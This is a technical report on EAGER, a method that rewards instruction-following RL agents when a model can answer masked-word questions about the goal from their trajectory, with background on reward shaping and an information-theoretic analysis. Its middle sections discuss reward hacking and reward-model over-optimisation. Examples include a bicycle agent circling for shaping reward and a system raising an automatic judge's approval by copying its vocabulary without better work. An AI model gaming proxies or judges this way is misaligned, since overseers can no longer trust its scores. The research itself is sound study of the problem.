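# Rewarding instruction-following agents by whether questions about the goal can be answered, and how such rewards are over-optimised

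## Background: instructions, sparse rewards and question answering as a measure

A language-instructed agent is a computer system that receives a goal in words, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box", and acts in an environment to reach it. The environment may be a simulated room, a video game, a web browser or a table with a robot arm. Engineers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Someone therefore has to design a way to score the agent's behaviour against the instruction. *EAGER* (Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes to do part of this with questions. Its system generates questions from the instruction and rewards the agent when a model can answer them from a record of what the agent did.

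### A reward that rarely comes

An agent's policy is the rule, learned in training, by which it chooses actions. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions that ends in a final state. If the environment pays a reward r at every step (usually zero), the return of the trajectory is the sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives after twenty steps adds about 0.36 to the return. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many attempts.

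The obvious reward for an instruction is 1 when the agent has done what the instruction describes and 0 otherwise. Carta and colleagues study this task reward in a setting that also limits the number of steps. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row from four possible actions, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts, and every attempt before the first success scores 0. Carrying the right ball to the wrong box scores the same as walking into a wall, so the reward gives training no basis for reinforcing one over the other. Researchers call such a reward sparse.

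### Paying for progress

The usual remedy is a shaping reward, an extra reward during training that guides the agent towards the task reward, but it is easy to get wrong. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) is the standard analysis, and Klassen's lecture slides on that paper (2016) describe the best-known failure. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. The bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball. Its rewards for touching the ball can outweigh the one for scoring.

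Two steps are enough to show the fault. The numbers are from Klassen's example: each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, there is no discounting, and a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. Moving forward from A to B then gives −1 + 3 = 2, and moving back from B to A gives −1. A round trip returns the agent to where it started with a net reward of 1, so with no time limit, just over a hundred round trips give more reward than reaching the goal.

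Ng and colleagues' repair is to charge for going back exactly what the designer paid for going forward. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and let the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ be

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action. In the example, set Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3. The forward step still earns 2, but the step back now costs 4, and the round trip loses 2 points, just as it did before anyone added a shaping reward. The theorem states that with any shaping reward of this form, every policy that is optimal with the extra reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

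This happens because the potentials cancel. In the sum of the discounted shaping rewards along a trajectory of N steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero where attempts end, all attempts from the same start lose the same amount, Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did on the way. The ranking of policies therefore does not change, and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change apart from rescaling the original reward may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

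One of the paper's experiments comes close to rewarding an agent for completing parts of an instruction. An agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and the potential rose with each flag collected. Potentials like this one cut learning time substantially, but they do not always help as much. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the size of the environment's own rewards. The guarantee is also relative to the task reward, so if that reward misdescribes what the person wanted, potential-based shaping preserves the mistake.

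### Where the questions came from

A designer who wants to reward progress still has to define it. Carta and colleagues object that earlier methods needed an engineer to choose the intermediate objectives, detect when the agent had met them, or set the rewards. They borrowed a solution from another field, the automatic grading of summaries.

The most widely used grading measure there, ROUGE, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. This costs human labour for every document, and a good summary may share few words with the reference. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, did without the reference, building on several earlier question-based measures. Take a one-sentence source:

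*The museum closed on Tuesday after a pipe burst in the basement.*

Suppose a question generator draws two questions from a source document, "When did the museum close?" and "What burst in the basement?", and keeps the answers, "Tuesday" and "a pipe". A question answerer then reads only the summary, "The museum closed on Tuesday." It can answer the first question, but for the second it should return a special output meaning that the summary contains no answer. If the two questions count equally, the summary has a recall of one half.

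Recall doesn't penalise a summary for including invented content, so QuestEval also measures precision. It generates questions from the summary, looks for the answers in the source, and scores the share of matching words between the summary's answers and the source's. Here precision is 1, since everything in the summary is in the source. The final score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. In the full system, the generator picks out nouns and names as answers, writes a question for each, and discards any question that the answerer gets wrong even when given the source. Another model estimates which questions matter most.

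Precision requires the two answers to match, but recall only requires that the summary seem to contain *some* answer, because a strict match would mark "ACL" wrong where the source has "Association for Computational Linguistics". Scialom and colleagues accept that a summary can therefore gain recall for a false answer. They illustrate this with a news story about a guard who slipped at Buckingham Palace. One summary moves the fall to St James's Palace, and another leaves the place out. When asked "Where was the Changing of the Guard held?", the question-answering model finds no answer in the second summary, so recall drops. It returns St James's Palace from the first, and only a comparison with the source's answer exposes the mistake.

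On a large collection of summaries graded by experts, QuestEval's scores had an average correlation of 0.335 with human judgement across four qualities. ROUGE's correlation was about 0.12 with one reference summary and 0.22 with eleven. QuestEval was clearly better, but its correlation was still low enough that a bad summary could easily score well.

Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *Data-QuestEval*, extended the measure to texts written from tables. A few collections of questions about tables existed, but models trained on them would have worked only for the kinds of table they covered. To train the measure's two components, the researchers instead took tables paired with written descriptions, generated questions from the descriptions, and attached them to the matching tables. On short descriptions of database facts, the resulting scores correlated at 0.735 with human ratings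 of whether the text had the meaning right, against 0.64 for the best earlier measure, but on biographies written from much larger Wikipedia tables the correlation was only 0.18.

Carta and colleagues took the last step by treating the goal like a source document and the trajectory like its summary. If a model can tell from watching an attempt that the ball was red and the box blue, then the attempt carries information about the instruction, much as a faithful summary carries information about its document. In their system, each question is the instruction with a word masked. Scialom and colleagues used their scores to grade finished texts, whereas a reinforcement learning agent spends its whole training searching for behaviour that raises the score.

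### What happens when a measure becomes the target

A proxy reward is a measurable score that stands in for the actual goal. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without achieving that goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. Under it, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

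Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but never reverses the owner's preferences between two sets of rooms. If it is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner much prefers. Such safe omissions are rare. Once policies may choose actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that are constant, which give the robot nothing to learn from.

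By that standard nearly every useful reward is hackable, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the definition is too strict to separate good proxies from bad. They start from a base policy, some ordinary way of behaving. A proxy qualifies if it correlates with the true reward in situations the base policy meets, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Average traffic speed, for instance, is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as they usually do. This definition is closer to practice, but it excludes cases in which the proxy rises and the true reward stays the same, which this report also counts as reward hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes one such case, in which a revised prompt raised the share of a system's explanations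 that an automatic judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

Over-optimisation is training on a proxy past the point where a higher proxy score still means better achievement of the goal. The classic measurements are in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model, a network that scores answers, and called its score the gold reward. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller reward models as proxies, then optimised a language model against a proxy while tracking both scores. They tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, in which the model writes n answers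 and the one the proxy scores highest is kept.

The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's outputs have drifted from the original's. Two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

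α reflects the early gain and β how quickly it erodes. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparison data raised the peak. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a small one.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to proxies that fail outside the range of their training data. For example, longer answers may be better among the examples a proxy was trained on, but the optimised model keeps lengthening its answers long after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus ordinary independent noise, selection would partly favour noise, and the gold score would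 still rise, only more slowly.

Later work has confirmed the pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) documents the same rise and fall in best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems. In the analysis of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, the damage comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers, and a proxy that ranks only the top tenth correctly can do nearly as well as a perfect one. Gao and colleagues had left open how far one may safely optimise with a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the permitted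 KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy. By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40 per cent.

However, not every proxy produces this curve. A proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere never causes a decline. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives the possible shapes for best-of-n and similar methods, and as Wahi notes, they include steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. In robot training, *CriticHack* (2026) reports cases in which the overall success rate rose while one kind of mistake became more common. A check that waits for the average to fall would have missed these cases.

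## EAGER: questions made by masking words of the instruction

Carta and colleagues used the analogy between an attempt and a summary to design a reward that a program can compute after every action. Their system adds to the agent a question generator, which follows a fixed rule, and a question answerer, a neural network that they trained before the agent began to learn. The method changes only the reward, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

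### Four questions from one instruction

The generator hides one noun or adjective at a time. From "put the red ball next to the blue box" it makes four questions, and the hidden word is the answer to each:

1. put the ___ ball next to the blue box (*red*)
2. put the red ___ next to the blue box (*ball*)
3. put the red ball next to the ___ box (*blue*)
4. put the red ball next to the blue ___ (*box*)

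Standard language software can pick out nouns and adjectives, so nobody has to write the questions or decide which parts of the task deserve a reward. The drawback of this rule is that no question masks "put" or "next to", which the answerer receives only as context.

An earlier system, described in *Reinforced Cross-Modal Matching and Self-Supervised Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Navigation* (2018), also rewarded agents for trajectories from which a model could recover the written instruction. A network pre-trained on human demonstrations estimates the probability of the full instruction given the trajectory, and the agent's extra reward is that estimate, adjusted for the instruction's length. Because EAGER instead asks for one word at a time, it can reward the agent for the red ball before the agent has gone near the blue box.

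### How the agent earns a bonus

All four questions are open when an attempt begins. After every action, the program goes through the same routine:

1. It gives the answerer each open question, together with everything the agent has observed and done so far.
2. The answerer assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the program takes the most probable one. The possible answers are the words that the generator can hide, plus a special "no answer" for trajectories that do not settle the question.
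3. If the most probable answer is the hidden word, the agent receives a bonus proportional to that probability.
4. The program then removes the question from the list.

Written as a formula, the reward at step t becomes

r′ₜ = rₜ + λ · Σ p(â | q, τₜ)

where rₜ is the task reward, λ a constant that sets the size of the bonuses, τₜ the trajectory up to step t, q an open question and â the answerer's most probable answer to it. The sum covers only the questions for which â is correct.

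Carta and colleagues also define a score for how well a whole trajectory τ matches a goal g:

m(g, τ) = Σₜ Σ_q p(â | q, τₜ) · 1[â is the correct answer to q]

The inner sum runs over the questions still open at step t, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Each question adds to the score at most once, so with four questions the score lies between 0 and 4. The total bonus is λ times this score.

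EAGER makes the bonus depend on the answerer's confidence so that, among the many trajectories that can reveal the same words, the simplest scores highest. The paper reasons that a roundabout attempt would be harder to interpret and would leave the answerer less sure.

The events and confidence values in the following example attempt are invented. The time limit of 128 steps and λ = 2.4 are the real settings for the one-room version of this task.

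| Step | What the agent does | Question | Answer (invented confidence) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | walks past a green key | all four | "no answer" | 0 |
| 12 | picks up the red ball | 1 | "red" (0.60) | 1.44 |
| 13 | turns towards the boxes | 2 | "ball" (0.50) | 1.20 |
| 20 | stops beside a green box | 3 | "green" (0.40), wrong | 0 |
| 27 | moves on to the blue box | 3 | "blue" (0.70) | 1.68 |
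| 31 | puts the ball next to the blue box | 4 | "box" (0.90) | 2.16 |

The trajectory's score is 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.70 + 0.90 = 2.70, and the bonuses come to 6.48. The wrong answer at step 20 is not penalised, and question 3 can still be answered. Finishing at step 31 also earns a task reward of about 15.6, and the program subtracts the bonuses from it. This safeguard applies only to successful attempts.

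Suppose instead that the agent had wandered off after step 27 and run out of time. Its task reward would be 0, but it would keep bonuses totalling 4.32. An agent that spent the attempt walking into walls would get no reward, so the bonuses let training favour the better of the two failed attempts.

### Reading the whole attempt

The answerer sees the entire trajectory up to the current step, not only the current state. This matters because different instructions can lead to the same final state. "Put the red ball next to the blue box" and "put the blue box next to the red ball" both end with the two objects side by side. If a grey key happens to lie beside a green ball in the same room, the final state also fits instructions that the agent never worked on. The trajectory shows the agent picking up the red ball, which helps the answerer tell which instruction it was following.

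A trajectory also contains the order of events. After an agent follows the instruction "put the blue key next to the red box before you open the grey door", the room looks the same whichever part the agent did first. The trajectory shows the order, but EAGER makes little use of it, since its questions are about objects and colours. Carta and colleagues acknowledge that breaking an instruction into questions loses the requirement to do one thing before another.

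Reading the whole attempt is also why EAGER removes answered questions. If the trajectory shows at step 12 that the ball is red, it still shows this at every later step. If the question remained, an agent could pick up the ball, stand still and collect the same bonus until time ran out.

Removing a question does not cancel the bonus already given for it, though. If the agent picks up the red ball, earns its bonus and then drops the ball in a far corner, the question stays removed and the agent keeps the bonus unless the attempt later succeeds. A potential that measured progress, of the kind Ng and colleagues proposed, would fall when the agent dropped the ball there, cancelling the reward. An answerer that used only the current state could also detect the setback. EAGER therefore rewards the agent for having at some time given evidence of part of the goal, though that part may no longer be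 in place when the attempt ends.

The method also requires many calls to the answerer. Until the agent answers a question, the program runs the answerer on four questions at each step, or 512 in an unsuccessful attempt of 128 steps. The answerer was also trained on complete trajectories but receives unfinished ones during the agent's training, so its early answers are less reliable.

### BabyAI

All the experiments took place in BabyAI, a simulated grid world of square rooms joined by doors that may be locked. The rooms contain boxes, balls and keys in six colours, including some that are irrelevant to the task. The agent can turn, move forward, pick things up, drop them and open doors. It sees only the part of the grid near it, with each tile represented by three numbers that give an object's shape, colour and state. A closed green door, for example, is (4, 1, 1). Because the agent doesn't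 have to learn to recognise objects in images, researchers use BabyAI to study exploration separately from vision. A program composes the instructions from a small vocabulary.

An agent that succeeds at step N out of a maximum of H receives 1 − 0.9N/H, so the reward falls from almost 1 for a quick success to 0.1 for success at the last step. An agent that fails receives 0. The researchers multiplied these rewards by 20 for training.

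They tested EAGER on four tasks:

- **PutNextTo-Local**: put one object next to another in a single room.
- **PutNextTo-Medium**: the same with two rooms.
- **Unlock-Medium**: open a locked door of a given colour, which requires first finding the key of that colour.
- **Sequence-Medium**: do two things in a stated order, such as moving a key and then opening a door.

### Training the answerer

The answerer is an episodic transformer, an existing type of network built to take in a complete attempt. Separate encoders convert the question, the observations and the actions into lists of numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, then relates these to one another, so it can connect the word "ball" in a question with the step at which the agent picked up a ball. It outputs a probability for each possible answer.

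Carta and colleagues used BabyAI's bot, which can solve the tasks, to generate 7,500 successful attempts at each of four kinds of task: picking up an object, opening an unlocked door, putting one object next to another, and sequences of these. They applied the masking rule to each instruction and trained the network to fill the gaps. The penalty was cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Nobody had to label the attempts by hand, because the masked words are the answers.

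An answerer trained only on the bot's efficient attempts returns "no answer" too often at the start of the agent's training, when the agent still moves inefficiently, so the agent gets few bonuses when it most needs them. To avoid this, the researchers replaced some of the bot's moves with random ones in 55 per cent of the attempts they generated, usually with a probability of one in ten but sometimes four or even eight in ten. They kept only the attempts that still succeeded. Agents learned faster with an answerer trained on this wider mixture, on both PutNextTo and Sequence.

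The researchers also trained the network on questions it should not answer, which they made by pairing some trajectories with questions from other instructions. If the bot has put a red box next to a blue ball, and the question is "take the red ___ next to the blue key", the right output is "no answer". The bot did carry a red box, but not to the blue key, so the network has to check the whole question and not just the words around the gap. The researchers were more likely to keep a pair if the two instructions shared more words. By their formula, the chance rises from about 10 per cent with no words in common to about 42 per cent with four.

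This procedure needs no human judgement about subgoals, but it needs thousands of recorded examples of the tasks being solved. In BabyAI these were easy to get because someone had already written a program that solves the tasks. In other environments, a person or another working agent would have to provide them.

### The methods it competed with

Carta and colleagues compared EAGER with two other shaping methods. One, *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), gives the agent a fixed bonus for completing a simpler instruction, such as "go to the red ball", that helps with the full one. One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction, and a second learns during training which simple instructions matter for which goals.

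The other, *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020), uses no language. It rewards actions that change the agent's surroundings, as measured in a network's learned representation. To stop the agent from switching back and forth between two very different states, it divides the reward by the square root of the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current attempt.

The third baseline was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with no shaping reward. EAGER, ELLA and RIDE all ran on top of PPO. The researchers trained each method four times, with different random seeds.

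The shaping methods require different human input. For ELLA, an expert must choose the family of simple instructions and set the reward for completing one. For EAGER, Carta and colleagues count only one human input, knowing which words are nouns and adjectives. They also list 7,500 bot trajectories per task for EAGER against 15,000 for ELLA, but the two numbers measure different things. Mirchandani and colleagues trained ELLA's first classifier on examples of states in which a simple instruction was or was not complete, and they argue that people can label such states quickly. EAGER's examples are complete, successful attempts, some of them at long tasks. EAGER replaces an expert's choice of subgoals with demonstrations, and in some environments the demonstrations would be harder to obtain.

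### Small margins on the simpler tasks

Carta and colleagues report that EAGER did better than ELLA, and clearly better than RIDE, on both versions of PutNextTo. They also plotted the agents' average paths in five randomly chosen single rooms. Agents trained with EAGER covered less ground and returned to the same tiles less often than agents trained with ELLA. This fits the idea that the questions guide the agent more finely than "go to" bonuses do, though five rooms are too few to prove it.

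The most detailed figures are for Unlock-Medium. The last column of the table gives the number of steps each average return would represent if every attempt succeeded.

| Method | Average final return | Standard deviation | Equivalent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAGER | 0.8903 | 0.011 | 15.6 |
| ELLA | 0.8765 | 0.0006 | 17.6 |
| RIDE | 0.8761 | 0.0002 | 17.6 |
| PPO alone | 0.8747 | 0.0021 | 17.8 |

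EAGER performed best, but its lead was equivalent to about two steps in an attempt that can last 128. The agent without a shaping reward did almost as well as those with ELLA and RIDE, so by the end of training the locked door was no longer much of an obstacle for any of them. Carta and colleagues describe these three agents as stuck in a local minimum, a policy that small changes do not improve, while the EAGER agent was still learning. Its continued learning would also explain its larger standard deviation.

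They report a difference between EAGER and ELLA with a p-value of 1.9 × 10⁻³¹, using Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups whose spreads may differ. Four runs per method cannot justify so small a p-value. If the standard deviations above describe the spread between runs, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.09. The published value presumably comes from treating many measurements from the same run as independent. The advantage may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published p-value suggests.

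It is also unclear why masking words should help with a locked door. "Open the green door" yields one question about the colour and one about the door, but neither mentions a key. ELLA's bonus for this task, by contrast, is for picking up keys, because an expert chose it. The answerer also never saw a locked door in training. It may start to answer "green" when the agent is carrying a green key, but the average returns are not enough to confirm this.

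Since EAGER and RIDE reward different things, the researchers also tried adding the two rewards together. The combination beat either method alone on Unlock-Medium but did worse on both PutNextTo tasks. They concluded that the result depends heavily on how much weight each bonus gets.

### A slow start and a late gain on Sequence

EAGER's most informative result came from Sequence-Medium, which has more than 1.5 million possible instructions, against 1,440 for PutNextTo-Medium, so an agent rarely sees the same one twice. ELLA outperformed EAGER for roughly the first 150 million frames (simulation steps). EAGER's agent was still making short, erratic attempts, for which the answerer mostly returned "no answer", so the agent received few bonuses to learn from.

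As the attempts grew longer, EAGER overtook ELLA. Between about 350 and 650 million frames, the two succeeded at nearly the same goals, mostly those without a "put next to". EAGER then pulled ahead because its agent began to master the harder half of the instructions, made up of the 40 per cent with one "put next to" and the 10 per cent with two.

Carta and colleagues explain the gap by how the two methods learn. ELLA uses the agent's own successes to learn which simple instructions are relevant, so it has few successes to learn from when the agent rarely achieves a goal. EAGER's answerer has already learned from successful sequences before the agent starts.

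Mirchandani and colleagues had met the same problem in their own experiments. ELLA treats simple instructions as relevant to a goal only if several successful attempts have them in common. If the agent succeeded twice at "put the red ball next to the blue box" but visited a grey key in only one of those attempts, ELLA drops the key. With over 1.5 million instructions, the agent rarely succeeds twice at the same one, so the irrelevant visits stay in. ELLA brought only marginal gains on their version of Sequence. EAGER therefore won most clearly on a task where its main competitor was already known to be weak. But agents outside a laboratory would also face large sets of instructions, and an answerer that carries over from one instruction to the next is an advantage there.

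### Could the examples have trained the agent directly?

An obvious alternative for a researcher with thousands of successful attempts is to train the agent to copy them, a method known as behavioural cloning. Carta and colleagues tried this with the answerer's training data. On PutNextTo-Local the cloned agent completed no goals, although it tended to move around the right objects. They point to earlier BabyAI experiments in which cloning needed at least 244,000 examples to master this task, more than thirty times as many as they had for it.

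Implicit Q-learning, which learns from the rewards as well as the actions in recorded attempts, also had a success rate of zero on PutNextTo-Local. It succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts on the much easier task of going to an object, which suggests that the code worked but there was too little data.

The answerer could learn from the same examples because its task is easier. It chooses one word from a short list after seeing what happened, whereas a cloned agent has to choose the right action dozens of times in a row, and one mistake can take it to a position that none of the examples covered. The random moves in the data, which helped the answerer, probably also made cloning harder.

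However, this comparison counts only demonstrations. A cloned agent learns without any practice, while EAGER's agent practised for more than 650 million frames on Sequence. EAGER trades demonstrations for practice, which makes sense in a simulator, where practice is easy to run. On a physical robot, practice could well be harder to get than demonstrations.

### Limits and later work

Carta and colleagues name three limits of their system: the answerer needs example trajectories before the agent's training starts, the language is synthetic, and the world is a two-dimensional grid. They propose to train the answerer while the agent learns, to use richer questions than masking can produce, and to move to ALFRED, a collection of household tasks with instructions written by people.

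No direct successor published between 2023 and late 2026 seems to have removed all three limits while still making questions from the goal. The team moved towards a different subject, using reinforcement learning to train language models as agents. ML Anthology's *Sigaud, Olivier* lists two later papers on this, from 2023 and 2024, that all four researchers wrote with others.

The closest follow-up, *Improve the efficiency of deep reinforcement learning through semantic exploration* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2023), cites EAGER and also rewards an agent through answers to questions. The agent arranges coloured balls on a simulated table. A classifier picks a question that suits the current scene from a stock of 256 yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a cyan ball to the left of the red one. An oracle, which they assume is always right, answers the question before and after the agent's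 action, and the agent earns a bonus if the answer changes. Over three runs, this method beat both plain PPO and an earlier method that asked all 256 questions at every step.

This approach applies the idea outside grid worlds and replaces the trained answerer with an assumed perfect one, but the language is still synthetic. The reward is also no longer tied to the goal, because the agent earns it for any change that a question can detect, whether or not the instruction called for it. By the formula, an agent that repeatedly pushed a ball to the left of another and back again could collect a bonus each time, since the formula has no equivalent of RIDE's count of visits or EAGER's removal of answered questions. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the bonuses shrank as training went on, so their agent seems not to have fallen into such a loop.

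*CAREL* (2024) also splits an instruction into sub-tasks, using hand-written rules, but does not use questions. Instead, it measures how closely each sub-task matches the attempt so far. When the match for a sub-task rises sharply, it deletes that sub-task from the instruction, so the agent reads only what is left to do. EAGER also crosses off what the agent has shown, but this affects only future bonuses, and the agent keeps reading the full instruction.

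*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) applies the idea furthest from grid worlds, to robots that must move around and handle objects. A language model splits an instruction in ordinary language into subgoals, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text, judges from the current and last observations whether the robot has completed them. The resulting score rises with each completed subgoal, and the researchers use it to set the agent's initial estimates of how much reward to expect. The vision-language model is given the full subgoal, whereas EAGER's model has to recover a hidden word from the agent's behaviour.

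## What an answered question says about the goal

When a model correctly names the hidden word after watching an attempt, it may have worked out the word from the agent's behaviour or from the room, or it may have guessed. Information theory provides a way to measure how much the behaviour contributed. It also shows why rewarding an agent for revealing the goal is not quite the same as rewarding it for achieving the goal.

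### Bits gained from watching

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about something before seeing any evidence. If a goal G takes each value g with probability p(g), its entropy is

H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

The unit of entropy is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the hidden word is equally likely to be any of six colours, its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

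Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the trajectory T reduces this uncertainty:

I(G; T) = H(G) − H(G | T) = H(G) + E[log₂ p(g | τ)]

Here p(g | τ) is the true probability of the goal g given the trajectory τ, and E is the average over goals and the trajectories the agent produces for them. In practice nobody can calculate p(g | τ), because that would require knowing how often the agent produces every possible trajectory under every possible instruction.

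Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm* (2003), got round a problem of this kind by putting another model's estimate, q(g | τ), in place of the true probability. For any one trajectory, the substitution lowers the expected logarithm by

Σ p(g | τ) log₂ [p(g | τ) / q(g | τ)]

This is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the estimated ones, and it is never negative. The substitution can therefore only make the total smaller, which gives a lower bound:

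I(G; T) ≥ H(G) + E[log₂ q(g | τ)]

The two sides are equal when the estimates match the true probabilities. Barber and Agakov studied noisy communication channels, in which a sender encodes a message and a receiver decodes it. In EAGER, the message is the hidden word, the agent encodes it in behaviour, and the question answerer decodes it. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same derivation of the bound for a trajectory and the task behind it, and *Escaping Local Views* (2026) still uses the bound for teams of agents.

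Suppose the answerer gives the right colour a probability of 0.9 in every attempt. Since log₂ 0.9 is about −0.15, the trajectories carry at least 2.43 bits about the colour. They actually carry all 2.58, because the right colour always gets the highest probability. The bound is 0.15 bits lower because that probability is 0.9 rather than 1. If the answerer gives each colour a probability of one sixth, the bound is zero, since log₂ (1/6) is −2.58 and cancels the entropy exactly. Confident mistakes lower the bound sharply. If the right colour gets 0.9 in nine attempts out of ten but only 0.02 in the tenth, the bound drops to 1.88 bits.

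### When the room gives the answer away

The figure of 2.58 bits applies only if all six colours are still possible when the agent starts to move. If the question is "put the red ball next to the ___ box" and the room has only one box, which is blue, anyone who sees the room knows the answer, because the instruction must be possible to carry out. The entropy of the colour given the room is then zero, so the agent's behaviour can't reveal anything more about it. With two boxes, one blue and one green, the agent can reveal at most one bit.

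An answerer trained only to predict the hidden word would predict "blue" as soon as the box came into view, and the agent would get a bonus for looking around. The mismatched questions in EAGER's training data guard against this by training the answerer not to answer until the agent has taken the relevant action, even if the colour is obvious. Carta and colleagues checked a hundred attempts in which the answer could have been inferred by elimination or from the wording alone, and found none in which the answerer gave it at the start.

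This training improves the reward, because the bonus then depends more on what the agent did than on how the room was furnished. It also makes the answerer worse as measured by the bound, because the answerer does not give a word it could have worked out.

### Paying the probability itself

EAGER's bonus depends on the probability the answerer assigns to the hidden word, not on the logarithm of that probability. The table compares the bonus with the bound for a question about six colours. As before, λ sets the size of the bonuses.

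| Probability of the right colour | Contribution to the bound | EAGER's bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.43 bits | 0.90λ |
| 0.60 | 1.85 bits | 0.60λ |
| 1/6, all colours equal | 0 | 0.17λ if the guess is right, otherwise 0 |
| 0.02, another colour preferred | −3.06 bits | 0 |

EAGER therefore rewards lucky guesses. A wrong answer carries no penalty and leaves the question open, so an answerer that picked a colour at random at each step would have an 84 per cent chance of picking the right one within ten steps, whatever the agent did. The "no answer" option lets the answerer decline to guess.

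The researchers tested the "no answer" option and the weighting by confidence on the PutNextTo task. They trained agents with the full system, without the option, with a fixed bonus of 1 for each correct answer instead of the weighting, and with both changes. Each feature made learning faster on its own. This would be expected if lucky guesses were a real problem, since the option makes them rarer and the weighting reduces the reward they earn.

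The answerer still guessed some of the time. Over a hundred attempts at PutNextTo in a single room, the researchers counted how many tries it needed to answer correctly once it had first returned something other than "no answer". It took an average of 4.37 tries for the first object's colour, 2.55 for the first object, 1.69 for the second colour and 1.25 for the second object. Blind guessing among six colours takes six tries on average if wrong guesses can be repeated and 3.5 if they cannot. The bonus for the first colour must therefore often have rewarded something close to a lucky guess, although agents still learned well with it.

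EAGER's score is therefore not an estimate of mutual information. The program removes a question at the first correct answer, so an agent that has made the answerer 60 per cent sure of the right word gains nothing by later raising that to 90. The average probability can also be high even if the right word got almost no probability in a few attempts, which would sharply lower the average logarithm. Barber and Agakov did prove a connection in the other direction: raising their bound also raises a lower limit on the probability of reconstructing the message correctly. The bound explains why answers can carry information about the goal, but it doesn't guarantee that a higher EAGER score means more information.

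### How accurate the answerer has to be

The bound is loose when the answerer's probabilities are far from the true ones. To measure how much this matters, Carta and colleagues saved one answerer at several stages of its training and used each version to reward new agents on the single-room PutNextTo task. Above 56 per cent accuracy on test questions, a more accurate answerer made little difference to the agents' learning curves.

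Early in the agent's training, the poorer versions of the answerer got more questions right than the better versions, because their probabilities were spread more evenly and they often hit the right word by chance. The better versions mostly returned "no answer" and gave no bonus, yet their agents learned faster because the few bonuses they received were informative. With a poor answerer, the share of correct answers first rose as the agent shifted towards behaviour that the answerer got right, then fell once the agent had learned to finish the task. This is a mild case of an agent adapting to its proxy, and it ended because the task reward came to dominate.

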